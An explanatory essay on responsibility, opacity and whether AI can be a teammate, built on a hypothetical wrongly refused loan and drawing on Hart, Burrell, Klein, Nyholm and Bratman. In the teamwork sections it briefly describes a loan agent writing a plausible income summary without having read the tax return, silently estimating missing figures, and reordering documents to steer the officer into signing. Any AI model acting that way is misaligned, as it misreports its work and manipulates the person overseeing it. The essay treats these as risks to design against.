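# Opaque AI reasoning, responsibility in human-AI teams, and whether AI can be a teammate

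## What do responsibility, opacity and teamwork mean here?

In human-AI decision-making, a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system both contribute to a decision. Banks use it in lending, employers in shortlisting candidates, and hospitals in reading scans. Usually the system recommends and a person decides. Most of these systems are built with machine learning, in which engineers run a program that fits a rule to past cases instead of writing the rule themselves. The people who use the system often cannot tell why it made a particular recommendation. Philosophers, lawyers and designers disagree about who should answer for a joint decision that harms someone, and about whether the system is a tool or something closer to a colleague. They disagree partly because "responsible", "opaque" and "teammate" each have several meanings, and an argument that holds for one meaning can fail for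 another.

### A refused loan

A loan officer at a bank decides on personal loan applications with the help of an AI system. The bank bought the system from a developer, who trained it on records of past loans to predict which borrowers would default. For each application, the officer sees a risk score and a recommendation to approve or refuse, but no reasons. She also has the applicant's file, and she can overrule the recommendation. This makes her a *human in the loop*, meaning a person who must approve, or can overrule, an AI system's output before it takes effect. Her manager gives her about ten minutes per application and wants a written note whenever an officer departs from the recommendation.

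The system recommends refusing a loan to a self-employed translator who meets every condition in the bank's lending policy. The officer finds nothing alarming in the file, wonders whether the system has detected something she missed, and refuses the loan. The refusal is a mistake. Few borrowers in the training records were self-employed, and the model treats uneven monthly income as a warning of default even when the yearly total is ample. Neither the bank's staff nor the developer knows this.

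The translator could direct her complaint at several parties. The officer signed the refusal. The manager arranged the work so that agreeing with the system was quicker than disagreeing. The bank chose the system and profits from it, and the developer built it. The AI system itself recommended refusal, and the officer would have approved the loan without that recommendation.

### What "responsible" can mean

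The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to show how many meanings the word "responsible" can have in a single paragraph. *Hart on Responsibility* lists the four senses he distinguished: role, causation, liability and mental capacity. Much current writing on AI starts from his list. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) assume that people have the capacity and treat moral responsibility as a separate sense.

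*Causal responsibility* means only being a cause, not necessarily the main one. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether something was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. The recommendation and the officer's willingness to go along with it were together enough for the refusal, but neither was enough alone, so both were causes. The lopsided training records were an earlier cause. An AI system can be causally responsible in this sense, just as a storm can.

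*Role responsibility* covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. The officer's role is to read the file and judge it. The manager is responsible for how the lending desk runs, even though she never saw this application. Cane (2016) explains in *Role Responsibility* that this kind of responsibility in public institutions rests on authority and power, not on physical or mental capacity, and the point carries over fairly naturally to a bank. Porter and colleagues add that a role should be practically achievable. If the bank expects the officer to catch a model's errors in ten minutes without seeing any of its reasons, one can fault the assignment before asking how well the officer carried it out.

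*Moral responsibility* here means being a fitting target of blame or praise for an action or outcome. Causing an outcome is not enough to make someone morally responsible for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that anyone should blame them.

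*Answerability* means that a person can rightly be asked to give and defend reasons for an action. It comes before blame. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), a paper on criminal law, gives the example of a driver who has damaged a parked car. The owner should not blame him straight away, but she can expect an explanation. He may have a justification (he swerved to avoid a child) or an excuse (the steering failed although he maintained the car well). Either would avert blame, but by offering one he accepts that he has to explain the damage. He avoids having to answer for it only if somebody else did it, or if, say, an unforeseeable fit had left him unconscious at the wheel.

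The loan officer is in the same position as the driver. She owes the translator an account of the refusal even if she did nothing wrong, but she has little to offer. "The system advised against it" explains her conduct but gives no reason to think the translator is a bad risk. So opacity can damage answerability before anyone has settled who is to blame.

The sources disagree about whether an agent must have acted voluntarily and with adequate knowledge before being asked for reasons. Porter and colleagues base the request on those conditions, but according to *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, people must typically answer morally even for harm they cause by innocent accident. The second view seems better for lending, because an applicant cannot find out whether the loan officer had control and knowledge until she hears the officer's answer.

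*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate or to suffer a penalty, though *Legal and Moral Responsibility* uses the word more widely, to include moral blame. A person can be liable without being morally at fault. Some criminal offences require no proof that the defendant knew, or could have known, what he was doing, and an employer can be liable for an employee's wrongs. *What's my role?* (2024), on responsibility for safety-critical AI, notes that such vicarious responsibility does not require any causal contribution.

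Different parties can be responsible in different senses. A court might order the bank to compensate the translator although nobody there deserves blame. The officer might have to answer for the refusal even if she is blameless. If she had disliked the translator and used the recommendation as a pretext, she would deserve blame. But if the translator then got the same loan elsewhere that afternoon, there might be no loss for a court to compensate. It also matters to whom someone is responsible. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, which *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises in a discussion of military teams, treats responsibility as a relation between parties. The officer may owe her manager a note and the translator a reason, and writing the note would not meet her obligation to the translator.

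### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions on moral responsibility. The *control condition* requires that a person had enough control over what happened. The *epistemic condition* requires that they knew, or should have known, the relevant facts about what they were doing.

In an influential account, set out in a 1998 book that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, John Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person controls an action in the relevant sense when it comes from a process of their own that responds to reasons. The officer therefore doesn't meet the control condition just because she could have pressed the other button. A hypnotised person fails it because he would act the same way whatever reasons there were. An officer who reads each file, and would overrule the system on finding a plain error, meets it. If after a year of mostly sound recommendations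 she confirms every one regardless of the file, she still has the power to overrule the system, but her decisions no longer respond to the facts of each case. She may still be to blame for having slipped into the habit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the epistemic condition with the example of John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill. Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. To be blameworthy, John would plausibly have to be aware of what he is doing under the right description, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and the alternatives open to him. If he takes the button for a light switch, he doesn't meet the first of these requirements.

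The list shows that the officer is only partly ignorant. She knows that a refusal will hurt the applicant and that she could approve the application instead. But she doesn't know that she is turning away a qualified person because of irregular income, so she doesn't see what makes the refusal wrong.

Ignorance does not always excuse people. If John threw away the booklet that explained the button, or the officer skipped a training session that warned about self-employed applicants, the blame for that earlier lapse seems to carry over to what they did later, though how far is contested. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that people are to blame for their ignorance only if they brought it about while aware that they were acting wrongly, which would excuse many careless people. The everyday standard of "should have known" is much stricter.

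Other philosophers treat knowledge as part of control rather than a separate requirement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*. The two are connected for the officer, because she cannot base her decision on facts she cannot see. In the literature, a *responsibility gap* is a case where blame seems called for but no one meets both conditions.

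### Opaque to whom?

The most common definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was writing in 2009 about computer simulations. *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2022) quotes his definition, on which a process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements. "Epistemically" means "as regards knowledge". Opacity on this definition depends on the person and the time, so calling a system opaque is incomplete without saying to whom. A post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) paraphrases Humphreys as concerned with whether the decision-maker can survey the steps *in a timely manner*. The same process may therefore be opaque to an officer with ten minutes but not to an auditor with a month.

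Taken strictly, the definition makes almost every complicated process opaque, since hardly anyone knows all the relevant elements of one. A more practical definition for joint decisions is that a system is opaque to a person when that person cannot learn, in terms they can use, why it produced its output. Which terms they can use depends on what they are trying to do. *Inspectability* is the degree to which someone can examine the grounds of an output, by whatever method. An *explanation* is any account of why the system gave that output, even a false one. Language models can also write a *reasoning trace*, which is step-by-step text alongside the answer that may or may not report what produced the answer.

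Where does opacity come from? Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper on machine learning names three sources, and they call for different remedies.

- **Secrecy.** The developer keeps the model confidential to protect its business, or the bank hides the criteria so that applicants cannot game them. Disclosure would cure this.
- **Lack of expertise.** The officer could read the model's documentation and its code and be none the wiser. Training helps, or a colleague who can translate.
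- **The scale and form of learned models.** An old-fashioned scorecard with ten weighted items fits on a page, and anyone with a pencil can check it. A neural network passes the file through layers of arithmetic with thousands or millions of learned numbers, and the effect of one item depends on many others. An expert with full access can follow every multiplication and still have no reason to give the translator.

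*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* criticizes Burrell for not defining opacity, though it also identifies her third kind as a variant of Humphreys's concept. Alvarado (2021) raises a more substantial objection in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*. Standard accounts trace opacity to some limitation of the observer, such as missing skill or the nature of human minds, but Alvarado argues that some opacity in machine learning and simulation does not arise from such limitations. If so, training people will not be enough to remove it. The relative definition can still hold, because people examine a system for different purposes even if it is opaque to all of them.

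The people involved in the translator's loan show the difference. The developer can open the model, vary an input and rerun it ten thousand times. The model's scale and form hinder him, but secrecy and lack of expertise hardly do. He wants to find and repair faults, so he needs to know how the model behaves across many cases. He has never heard of the translator. The officer knows the translator's file well but faces all three obstacles. Before she signs, she needs to know whether the recommendation rests on something that should change her mind. The translator may not even know that the bank used an AI system. She wants to know which fact counted against her and whether she can dispute it, so a map of the network would be useless to her.

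*Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) bases its account of explainable AI on the idea that different stakeholders need answers to different questions about the same system. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) goes further, arguing that what matters is whether affected people can challenge outcomes and trust the institutions in charge, not whether anyone can see inside the machine. That priority is reasonable for the translator but less useful to the officer, who has to decide before there is an outcome to challenge.

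Kubyshkina and Petrolo define an algorithm as opaque to anyone who lacks justification for any one of three things: its input, its procedure or its output. They count the input's relation to the data on which the developer trained the model as part of the input. The translator's problem began with that relation, because the training records contained few self-employed borrowers. An officer who understood the network's arithmetic perfectly but didn't know this could still have missed the problem.

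### Three things one can know about a system

People who say they "understand" an AI system may mean that they know how it works in general, why it gave a particular output, or how often it is right, and they can know one of these without knowing the others.

Suppose the developer tells the officer that the model learned from 200,000 past loans and predicts default from income, debts and payment history. She now knows roughly how it works, but not why it turned down the translator. Suppose instead she learns that it turned down the translator because the monthly deposits were uneven. She can compare that with the tax returns in the file and see that it is a poor reason, but she doesn't know how accurate the model will be for other applicants. Or suppose she learns only that its predictions proved correct in 94 cases out of 100. That is a good reason to take the recommendation seriously, but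 she still can't tell whether the model is wrong about the translator.

Success rates in lending are also incomplete, because the bank never observes whether the borrowers it refuses would have repaid. The record therefore shows wrong approvals much more clearly than wrong refusals, such as the translator's.

### Two senses of "teammate"

A *teammate in the functional sense* is a system that coordinates with people on a shared task and has its own role in it, whatever its moral status. A *teammate in the responsible sense* is a partner that can bear part of the responsibility for what the team does.

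The loan system as described is barely a teammate even functionally, because it only posts a score. A better system could request a missing tax return, warn the officer when an application resembles few past cases, and leave her the files it handles badly. That would be recognisable teamwork, but it wouldn't affect whether the translator could fittingly resent the system or expect it to make amends. Similarly, nobody holds a guide dog to account for a collision, even though it coordinates closely with its owner.

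Porter and colleagues assume at the outset that an AI system can hold tasks but no moral or legal duties, on the ground that such systems cannot choose not to act as they do. They note that other philosophers base the same conclusion on a lack of consciousness or understanding. Because Porter and colleagues assume the conclusion, the responsible sense still needs an argument of its own. The philosophy of blame distinguishes an *excuse*, which clears someone who is in general a proper target of blame, as the officer is, from an *exemption*, which applies to those who are not candidates for blame at all, such as very young children. A system might be exempt however well it coordinates, so the functional sense cannot supply the missing argument.

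Confusing the two senses does harm in two ways. If the bank writes to the translator that "the officer and our AI colleague" reached the decision jointly, it invites her to assign part of the blame to a party that may be unable to carry any. Porter and colleagues warn that talk of transferring responsibility to AI lets people and institutions diminish their own. The opposite mistake is to conclude that because nobody can blame the AI, it is just a tool and we can learn nothing from research on teamwork. That would discard evidence about how people divide work with these systems and when they check them, which the bank needs no matter who is to blame.

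## What would make an AI system work as a teammate?

The loan system would have to do more than post a score to be a teammate in the functional sense. Researchers have disagreed since the 1960s about what a system needs to be a teammate and whether that is a good goal.

### A colleague or an extension of the person

In 1960 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider published "Man-Computer Symbiosis". Computers at the time could only work on problems that people had already formulated in full, so they were little help to someone still working out what the problem was. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, recounts that Licklider wanted people to think with a computer as they would with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own". Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart set out a different programme in "Augmenting Human Intellect". He treated a person and their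 language, tools, methods and training as a single system, and wanted engineers to develop all the parts together. His group's 1968 demonstration of this work included the computer mouse and hypertext.

Tong traces today's dispute over tools and teammates to these two texts and describes Licklider's partnership as "co-equal". That word doesn't fit well with the division of labour Licklider proposed, in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while the computer does the routine work needed to prepare for a decision. The real difference between the texts seems to be that Licklider treats the machine as another party the user deals with, whereas Engelbart treats it as one part of a system the user works within.

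At the bank, Licklider's approach would let the officer try out ideas on the translator's file. For instance, she could ask what the risk would be if it were based on the yearly total instead of the monthly deposits. The bank could also take Engelbart's approach, which would draw attention to things that a better conversation would not change, such as the ten-minute limit, the rule about written notes and the officers' training.

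### Four requirements for joint activity

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, start from how people coordinate when they do something together. The participants must agree to work together, be able to predict and redirect one another, and maintain common ground. The ten challenges describe what software would need to do to meet these requirements.

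Software has changed a great deal since then. An *agent* today is usually a program that uses a large language model to plan the steps of a task and carry them out with other software. Given a bug report, a coding agent can read the relevant parts of a project, edit several files, update the tests and submit the result for a developer's approval. Suppose the bank gives the loan officer a similar agent that collects the documents, checks them against lending policy, obtains the risk score from the existing model and drafts the decision letter. How well would it meet the four requirements?

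Klein and colleagues call the agreement to work together, which is usually tacit, a *Basic Compact*. The parties commit to some shared goals, even if that sets back their own short-term goals, and agree to repair misunderstandings and to signal before dropping out. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital might turn on her hazard lights to warn other drivers that she is no longer predictable. In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that no automation "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into such an agreement.

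A current agent can produce much of a teammate's outward behaviour. It can restate the task, ask which of two tax years the officer means, and report that a document would not open. It is weaker at signalling trouble, because it must first detect the trouble. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that coherent output can mask weak grounding in evidence. If the agent fails to read the translator's tax return but writes a plausible summary of her income anyway, it has stopped doing its part without alerting the officer. Being a teammate in the functional sense requires only the right conduct, whether or not the agent has accepted the bank's goals. Klein and colleagues do require acceptance, and philosophers of joint action usually require some kind of shared intention.

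Agents are probably less predictable than the simple automation they replace. Klein and colleagues noticed early on that people readily hand tasks to simple, transparent mechanisms, but that a system that adapts to its user may become harder for the user to predict. Even the flight-management computers of the time left airline pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. Lou and colleagues identify three further sources of uncertainty in agents. An agent chooses and revises its steps while it works, so nobody can know its full course at the start. It generates text whose truth is difficult to establish. And its behaviour can change between tasks because someone has updated the model, altered its standing instructions or given it new tools. An officer who has spent a year learning where the agent makes mistakes may find that knowledge out of date without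 having heard of any update.

Klein and colleagues observe that bureaucracies with high staff turnover make up for missing shared experience with explicit procedures. The bank could do the same by having the agent run its checks in a fixed order, keeping one version in service for a set period and telling officers before changing it.

The AI also has to predict its human teammates. According to Lou and colleagues, agents model the people they work with by inferring their preferences and intentions, and they can get this wrong. An agent that detects that the officer rarely departs from the score might stop pointing out reasons to do so. But the reason she rarely departs from it may be that she has to write a note each time.

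Current agents do best on directability, the capacity to assess and change another party's actions as conditions change. The officer can interrupt the agent mid-file and tell it to use yearly income. The bank can also set limits on the agent's behaviour that people can alter without rewriting the code, which Klein and colleagues call policies. One policy might block the agent from sending any refusal before the officer signs it. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) pairs directability with observability, users' ability to see what the system is doing and will do next. The officer needs both because she won't interrupt a step she doesn't know about.

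People on a team direct each other, but Klein and colleagues' challenge on direction requires only that people can direct machines. An AI loan agent could reasonably do a little more, such as asking the officer to open the tax return before she signs. But if it could stop her from signing, the bank would have given it authority over her, and the bank can't decide whether to do that from a list of team skills.

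*Common ground* is the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share, and they have to keep checking that they still share them. During an Army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander called one of his staff to make sure he had seen it, because the technology gave the commander no way to tell.

Sharing a file doesn't give the loan agent and the officer common ground. The agent may have every figure in the translator's file but no information that the branch wants more freelance customers. Melo (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering*, describes a similar problem with coding assistants, which mostly work from the open file and nearby code and can miss a project's earlier decisions and unwritten conventions. Giving the loan agent every email and meeting note wouldn't solve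 the problem. Melo notes that extra material costs money, raises privacy problems and can make important information harder to find.

It is also hard to judge when to speak up. Klein and colleagues describe aircraft automation that compensates for ice on a wing without telling the crew. The crew may learn of the problem only when the automation is near its limit, and then have to take over unprepared. A loan agent does something similar when it estimates a missing month of income without telling the loan officer. Designers usually add an alarm at a fixed threshold, which tends to go off too early or too late. Messages also take attention, and an officer with ten minutes cannot read twelve warnings, so Klein and colleagues expect every team member to help limit the effort that coordination takes.

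They thought machines might one day join teams as a young child or a novice can, taking language literally and missing much of its nuance. That comparison no longer fits very well. Today's agents handle language and revise plans far better than it suggests, but they are less reliable than a sensible novice, who often knows when she is lost and asks for help.

### Where a tool ends and a teammate begins

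Definitions of a human-AI team range from very loose to very demanding. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies committee report mainly about military operations, quotes a loose one, which defines a team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. The report also draws on research on human teams, whose members have common goals, assigned roles and *interdependence*, meaning that each member's work depends on the others. The committee concludes that an AI system can be part of a team only if it is capable of interdependence and has some autonomy in carrying out its work. A soldier's gun and map fail this test, however heavily he relies on them, and so does a group of people who separately report to one superior and receive separate orders.

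To judge autonomy, the committee asks whom a system is independent of and for which actions, rather than how intelligent it is. A person who takes an action only when ordered to has low autonomy for that action, while space hardware that shuts itself down when it detects a fault has high autonomy.

Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, doubt that such definitions are precise enough to use. They quote a recent one that includes complementary capabilities, a common goal, changing roles, mutual communication, shared mental models and trust. They ask how anyone would use it to tell a teammate from a tool, and what it means to share a goal with an AI. They also contrast two arrangements that researchers call human-AI teams. In one, a person and an AI use face recognition to admit people to a building. In the other, two people and an AI take reconnaissance photographs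 on an aerial mission. When Hughes and Habli sorted 53 experimental papers by categories from team psychology, they found five main types of team.

Their categories suggest a more usable test. In *sequential* interdependence one member must act before another can, and in *reciprocal* interdependence two members go back and forth. The original loan system is at most sequential. It posts the score, the officer decides, and the score would be the same whoever the officer was. With a better agent, the dependence would run both ways. The agent would revise its assessment because the officer had pointed to the tax return, and she would revise hers because it had found a missed payment. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, also treats interdependence as central to making machines less like tools. Interdependence can't be the whole test, because a spreadsheet also recalculates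 when someone changes a cell. The agent would also need some discretion over its own part, which is why the committee's condition of autonomy is useful.

### The case for a powerful tool

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks designers should not aim to build a teammate. The National Academies committee quotes him asking whether designers can deliver on that image or whether users will be "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers words such as *supertool* and *active appliance*, which make it plain that the system serves people's goals and that people remain in control. His design argument, as Tong describes it, is that automation and human control are independent and that systems should have a lot of both. Designers have often assumed that more automation means less control. Tong's example is a digital camera, which handles light and image stabilisation by itself and leaves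 the photographer in control of the picture. Shneiderman also hopes that human-centred design will clarify responsibility.

The camera is a favourable example because a photographer can see at once whether the picture is good. The officer will never see whether the translator would have repaid, and fine control over an output is less useful to someone who can't judge it. Shneiderman's point about expectations seems stronger to me than the analogy suggests, because an officer who thinks of the agent as a colleague may take its silence to mean it checked the documents and found nothing missing.

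In Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team*, Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington objects that the word "partner" anthropomorphises AI. He argues that we have to consider a human partner's feelings, but with a machine only the answers matter, so we should treat it as a powerful tool. Karen Panetta of Tufts University thinks it is essential for people to partner with AI, but she wouldn't let it make decisions without humans in the loop. In practice, the two might give the bank similar advice.

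Other researchers disagree about what a teammate must be able to do. In *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a contributor to a human factors forum reports that some don't count autonomous agents as teammates because the agents lack robust mental models and have limited self-awareness. Others reply that a teammate need not have human cognitive abilities. The National Academies committee also rejects the idea that every teammate must be human. It concedes that the AI systems of 2022 were far from effective teammates, but defends the metaphor as a goal for design. Research on human teams can show designers how members back each other up, and the need for coordination grows as the technology becomes more capable.

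The committee also notes general agreement in the teaming literature that a human should be in charge. The dispute is therefore more about what each metaphor leads designers to build than about authority. Tong suggests that groups who think they are building a tool will prioritize human control and explainability, while those who think they are building a partner may prioritize autonomy and fluent conversation. If so, the word "teammate" could lead designers away from the warnings and handovers that Klein and colleagues wanted.

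The essays in *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025) address this debate. The title is about how to make AI systems, while the abstract is about how people should view them, and the answers can differ. The bank could give its agent every coordinating feature on Klein and colleagues' list and still tell staff to regard it as a tool. According to *What's in a Name?* (2026), evidence about the teammate label has not kept up with the label's popularity.

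A third proposal is the *sidekick*, a metaphor from popular and literary culture for a system that does its own work and also helps others do theirs. *Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* applies the metaphor to intelligence analysis, aircraft maintenance and missile defence. The paper claims that this produced design ideas that earlier approaches could not have, which is hard to verify. "Sidekick" does improve on "teammate" in one respect, because it makes clear that the system isn't in charge.

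### One label, different arrangements

Experiments on human-AI teams can inform this debate only if readers know what kind of team each one studied. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited the full texts of 86 papers selected from 419 records on human-AI teaming and AI-supported collaboration. Of the 86, 27 concerned one person and one AI system, and 23 concerned several human peers working with AI. Fourteen of the 27 one-person papers nevertheless used terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination" for their outcomes, as did 20 of the 23 papers on peer teams.

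Two medical studies are relevant to human-AI teaming. In one, endoscopists reviewed videos of lesions with and without AI support. In the other, physicians and nurses worked with an AI agent in simulated four-person intensive-care teams. Only the intensive-care study gives direct evidence about how clinicians coordinate with one another when they work with an AI.

Papers that used the same word also differed in who had control and responsibility. In 27 papers, one person kept the final decision, and 18 of these used terms for individual outcomes, such as reliance or confidence. In 29 others, a team shared responsibility, and 23 of these used terms for team outcomes. It was often hard to establish who had authority over the AI's output. Before the lead researcher settled disagreements, one pair of coders agreed on this for only a third of the 15 papers they could compare. Only 20 of the 86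 papers specified who could see the output. Shi and colleagues chose the papers for variety, so these counts don't show how common each arrangement is in the field.

An AI system can affect people differently depending on who sees its output. A score that only the officer sees is private advice, but if her manager receives a log of every time she departs from it, the score becomes a way of monitoring her and gives her a new reason to agree with it. An experiment in which one person privately takes advice from an AI may therefore be a poor guide to how officers behave at a bank that keeps such a log.

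### Asking "why did you change this?"

Melo observes that developers can usually ask a human teammate why she made a change, which requirement it addresses and what risks remain. Agents need some equivalent, which Melo illustrates with an invented example. After a recent change to a payment service, some refund requests fail, and a developer asks an agent for a fix. The agent gathers the fault report, the failing test, the last change to the refund code and two project rules, one on representing money and one on checking incoming data. It then adds a missing check.

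In its explanation, the agent identifies the change that introduced the fault, the test that now protects against it and the convention the fix follows. It also asks the developer to confirm its assumption that every legitimate request includes a payer's identifier. This is more useful than a description of what the new code does, because the developer can check each item against the project's records.

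The system has to record what the agent changed, which evidence it used, what rationale it gave and who approved the result as the work proceeds, because the agent can't reliably reconstruct this when someone asks later. Without that record, a language model can still write a fluent answer, but the developer has little to check it against. Even with the record, the stated rationale may not match what actually produced the change. Melo offers these requirements as proposals to test and reports no measured results.

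Suppose the officer notices that the loan agent has entered the translator's income as twelve monthly figures instead of a yearly total, and asks why. A good record would show which bank statements the agent used and which instruction it followed, so the officer could correct the entry. It would not show why the scoring model counts uneven months against the translator, because nobody wrote that rule down. Keeping records makes the agent's steps easier to inspect but leaves the scoring model just as opaque.

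The bank might add another agent to check the work, but Melo warns that agents with the same base model, instructions or source material may make the same mistakes, so their agreement can give a false impression of reliability. Shi and colleagues point out that logging an output doesn't create accountability unless the log reaches a person who can question, correct or justify the decision. For example, a log that only the developer reads doesn't help the translator.

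### Designing the work and answering for it

The functional criteria give the bank plenty of guidance on how to arrange the work, even if it hasn't decided whether the agent is really a colleague. The agent should mark every figure it has estimated and stop before any step the officer can't reverse. The officer needs notice of updates and enough time to use the control she formally has.

The criteria don't determine who owes the translator an answer. The National Academies committee rejects the assumption that members of a human-AI team have equal responsibility or authority, but this doesn't settle how to divide responsibility. Melo notes that in current practice the human developer remains formally responsible for changes made with AI, and argues that this is fair only when she has matching control. If an agent spreads a task over more steps than she can realistically inspect, she may have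 to answer for something she had no meaningful way to prevent. Better teamwork can therefore change what we can fairly expect of the officer.

An agent with complete records might also show the translator exactly which documents it used and what steps it took, but giving reasons on request would not by itself make the agent answerable for the refusal.

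## Can an AI share responsibility with the people it works with?

Suppose the loan agent has every team skill. It asks for missing papers, labels its estimates and lets the officer interrupt it, but the translator is still wrongfully refused a loan. To be a teammate in the responsible sense, the agent would have to bear some of the responsibility for that refusal. It might share responsibility because it acted jointly with the officer, just as people who rob a bank together share the blame. Or it might be appropriate to blame the agent itself, regardless of whom it worked with.

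One party's responsibility for a harm does not necessarily reduce another's. Two people who together push a stranger's car off a cliff can each be fully to blame. So even if the agent carried some responsibility, the bank could not simply subtract it from its own.

### Why Nyholm leaves responsibility with people

*Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, by the philosopher Nyholm (2017), begins with two car crashes from 2016. A self-driving Google car hit a bus in California, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a truck, the man in the Tesla died, and the company said its customer is always in control and responsible. Nyholm thinks either kind of answer can be right, depending on who supervises the car.

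He is arguing against philosophers who treat such machines as independent agents and conclude that nobody may be responsible for the harm they do. Unpredictability alone cannot have that result, he points out. People who knowingly use a dangerous device that works at random are responsible for the harm it causes. Robots would be different only if they were agents of some independent kind. So he asks what kind of agents they are, and distinguishes four grades by what an agent can do within a limited domain:

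- *Basic agency* means pursuing goals on the basis of representations of the surroundings. Nyholm borrows Philip Pettit's example of a robot that roams a room looking for objects of a certain shape and moves them when it finds them.
- *Principled agency* adds rules about how the agent may pursue its goals, as in sport.
- *Supervised and deferential agency* adds an authority, such as a referee, who can stop the agent or take over.
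- *Responsible agency* requires the ability to understand criticism of one's conduct and to respond by defending it or changing it.

An automated car has the first three. Its sensors and internal model guide it to a destination, it follows traffic rules, and a driver or an engineer can take control of it or alter it. It lacks the fourth because it can't discuss why it braked. Nyholm compares it to a small child, who acts under supervision and can't yet argue about the merits of what she does, though she can act in many more areas of life.

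Nyholm then uses the comparison to consider who starts the activity. A child who plays with her toys while a parent watches is acting on her own. If the parent tells her to rake the leaves and checks how she does it, they are acting together, even if she does most of the raking, because she is serving a goal that the parent set. Nyholm thinks cars and military robots are like the child raking leaves. The passenger picks the destination, designers and lawmakers decide how safely the car should drive, and commanders choose what the robot is for.

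Nyholm uses an analogy to connect collaboration to responsibility. He imagines an adult who starts a bank robbery and supervises a child, who carries the gun and does most of the work. The adult is responsible because he started and managed the robbery and is the only fully responsible agent of the two. By the same reasoning, a driver is responsible for a car he is supervising, and engineers are responsible for a car they monitor and keep updating. Nyholm allows that real responsibility gaps could arise if people lost control of a machine and could not stop it, but he doesn't analyse those cases.

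The loan agent fits Nyholm's pattern fairly well. The bank chose its purpose, policies restrict it, and the officer can interrupt it. But the supervisor Nyholm describes would step in if necessary, and the officer can do that only if she notices the need. His argument therefore puts responsibility on the human side without showing that this officer deserves it.

### Is supervision enough for acting together?

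One reply to Nyholm is that he is right about supervised agency but that it does not amount to collaboration. Two strangers who happen to walk side by side to the station are not walking there together, because they lack a shared intention. Philosophers disagree about what a shared intention is.

Margaret Gilbert holds that people who share an intention take on obligations to each other. That rules out any machine that can't have obligations. For John Searle, intentions of the form "we intend" are a basic biological phenomenon, which rules out machines as well. Michael Bratman's account is more hospitable, because he builds a shared intention out of ordinary individual ones. On his account, two parties intend to do something together when they meet three conditions:

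1. Each intends that they do it.
2. Each intends that they do it because of both of those intentions, and by way of plans that mesh.
3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

Two people's plans mesh when they could carry out both. Suppose two loan officers intend to clear a backlog together. Their plans mesh if one plans to do the business loans and the other plans to be finished by four, but not if each plans to do every file herself.

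The original scoring system fails the first condition. At most it has the goal of predicting default, and it has no representation of the officer. The officer doesn't need to think of herself and the system as "we" either, since she can just use the score. Similarly, Nyholm's car can take a passenger home without either intending that they drive home together.

The loan agent is a harder case. It can keep a plan that includes the officer's part, wait for her signature, and rearrange its steps when she tells it to use yearly income. Some philosophers think an intention is any internal state that plays the right role in producing behaviour. On that view, the agent's plan might count as an intention that it and the officer process the file together.

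Bratman's second condition is more demanding, because the agent would have to work through the officer's intention rather than bypass it. Suppose it had learned to leave awkward documents until last because she then signs more quickly. Their actions would fit together smoothly, but the agent would be steering her. Opacity makes the third condition difficult. If the officer can't inspect the agent well enough to distinguish a joint plan from friendly wording, she doesn't know that they share an intention, so it isn't common knowledge. The bank doesn't need them to share an intention, since it only wants the agent to do its part of the work.

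A defender of Nyholm could say that he means teams with someone in command. Scott Shapiro has suggested how to extend Bratman's account to such teams. In Shapiro's version, the person in charge intends that the subordinate adjust her plans to his orders, she intends to do so, and both know this. But the parties must still intend to act together, so a system that fails Bratman's first condition also fails to meet Shapiro's version.

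Nyholm's opponents can answer that even if people and machines don't collaborate, people are responsible for what machines do because they are responsible for how they use instruments, including instruments that are agents. Police, for example, use dogs to find drugs and subdue suspects. The trainer must prepare the dog properly and warn the handler about its dangers, and the handler must keep it away from bystanders. If someone exposes a bystander to a 5% risk of injury, it doesn't seem to matter whether the risk comes from a dog or an erratic machine. This also explains the adult's responsibility for the bank robbery, since the adult uses the child.

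The instrument view gives more specific advice about the translator's loan than Nyholm's does. On this view, the developer should have tested the model on the kinds of people who apply to this bank and disclosed how few self-employed borrowers it had learned from, and the bank should have asked about this. If everyone took reasonable care and the loan was refused anyway, then on this view the refusal was an accident for which nobody is to blame. People who worry about responsibility gaps may find that answer too easy.

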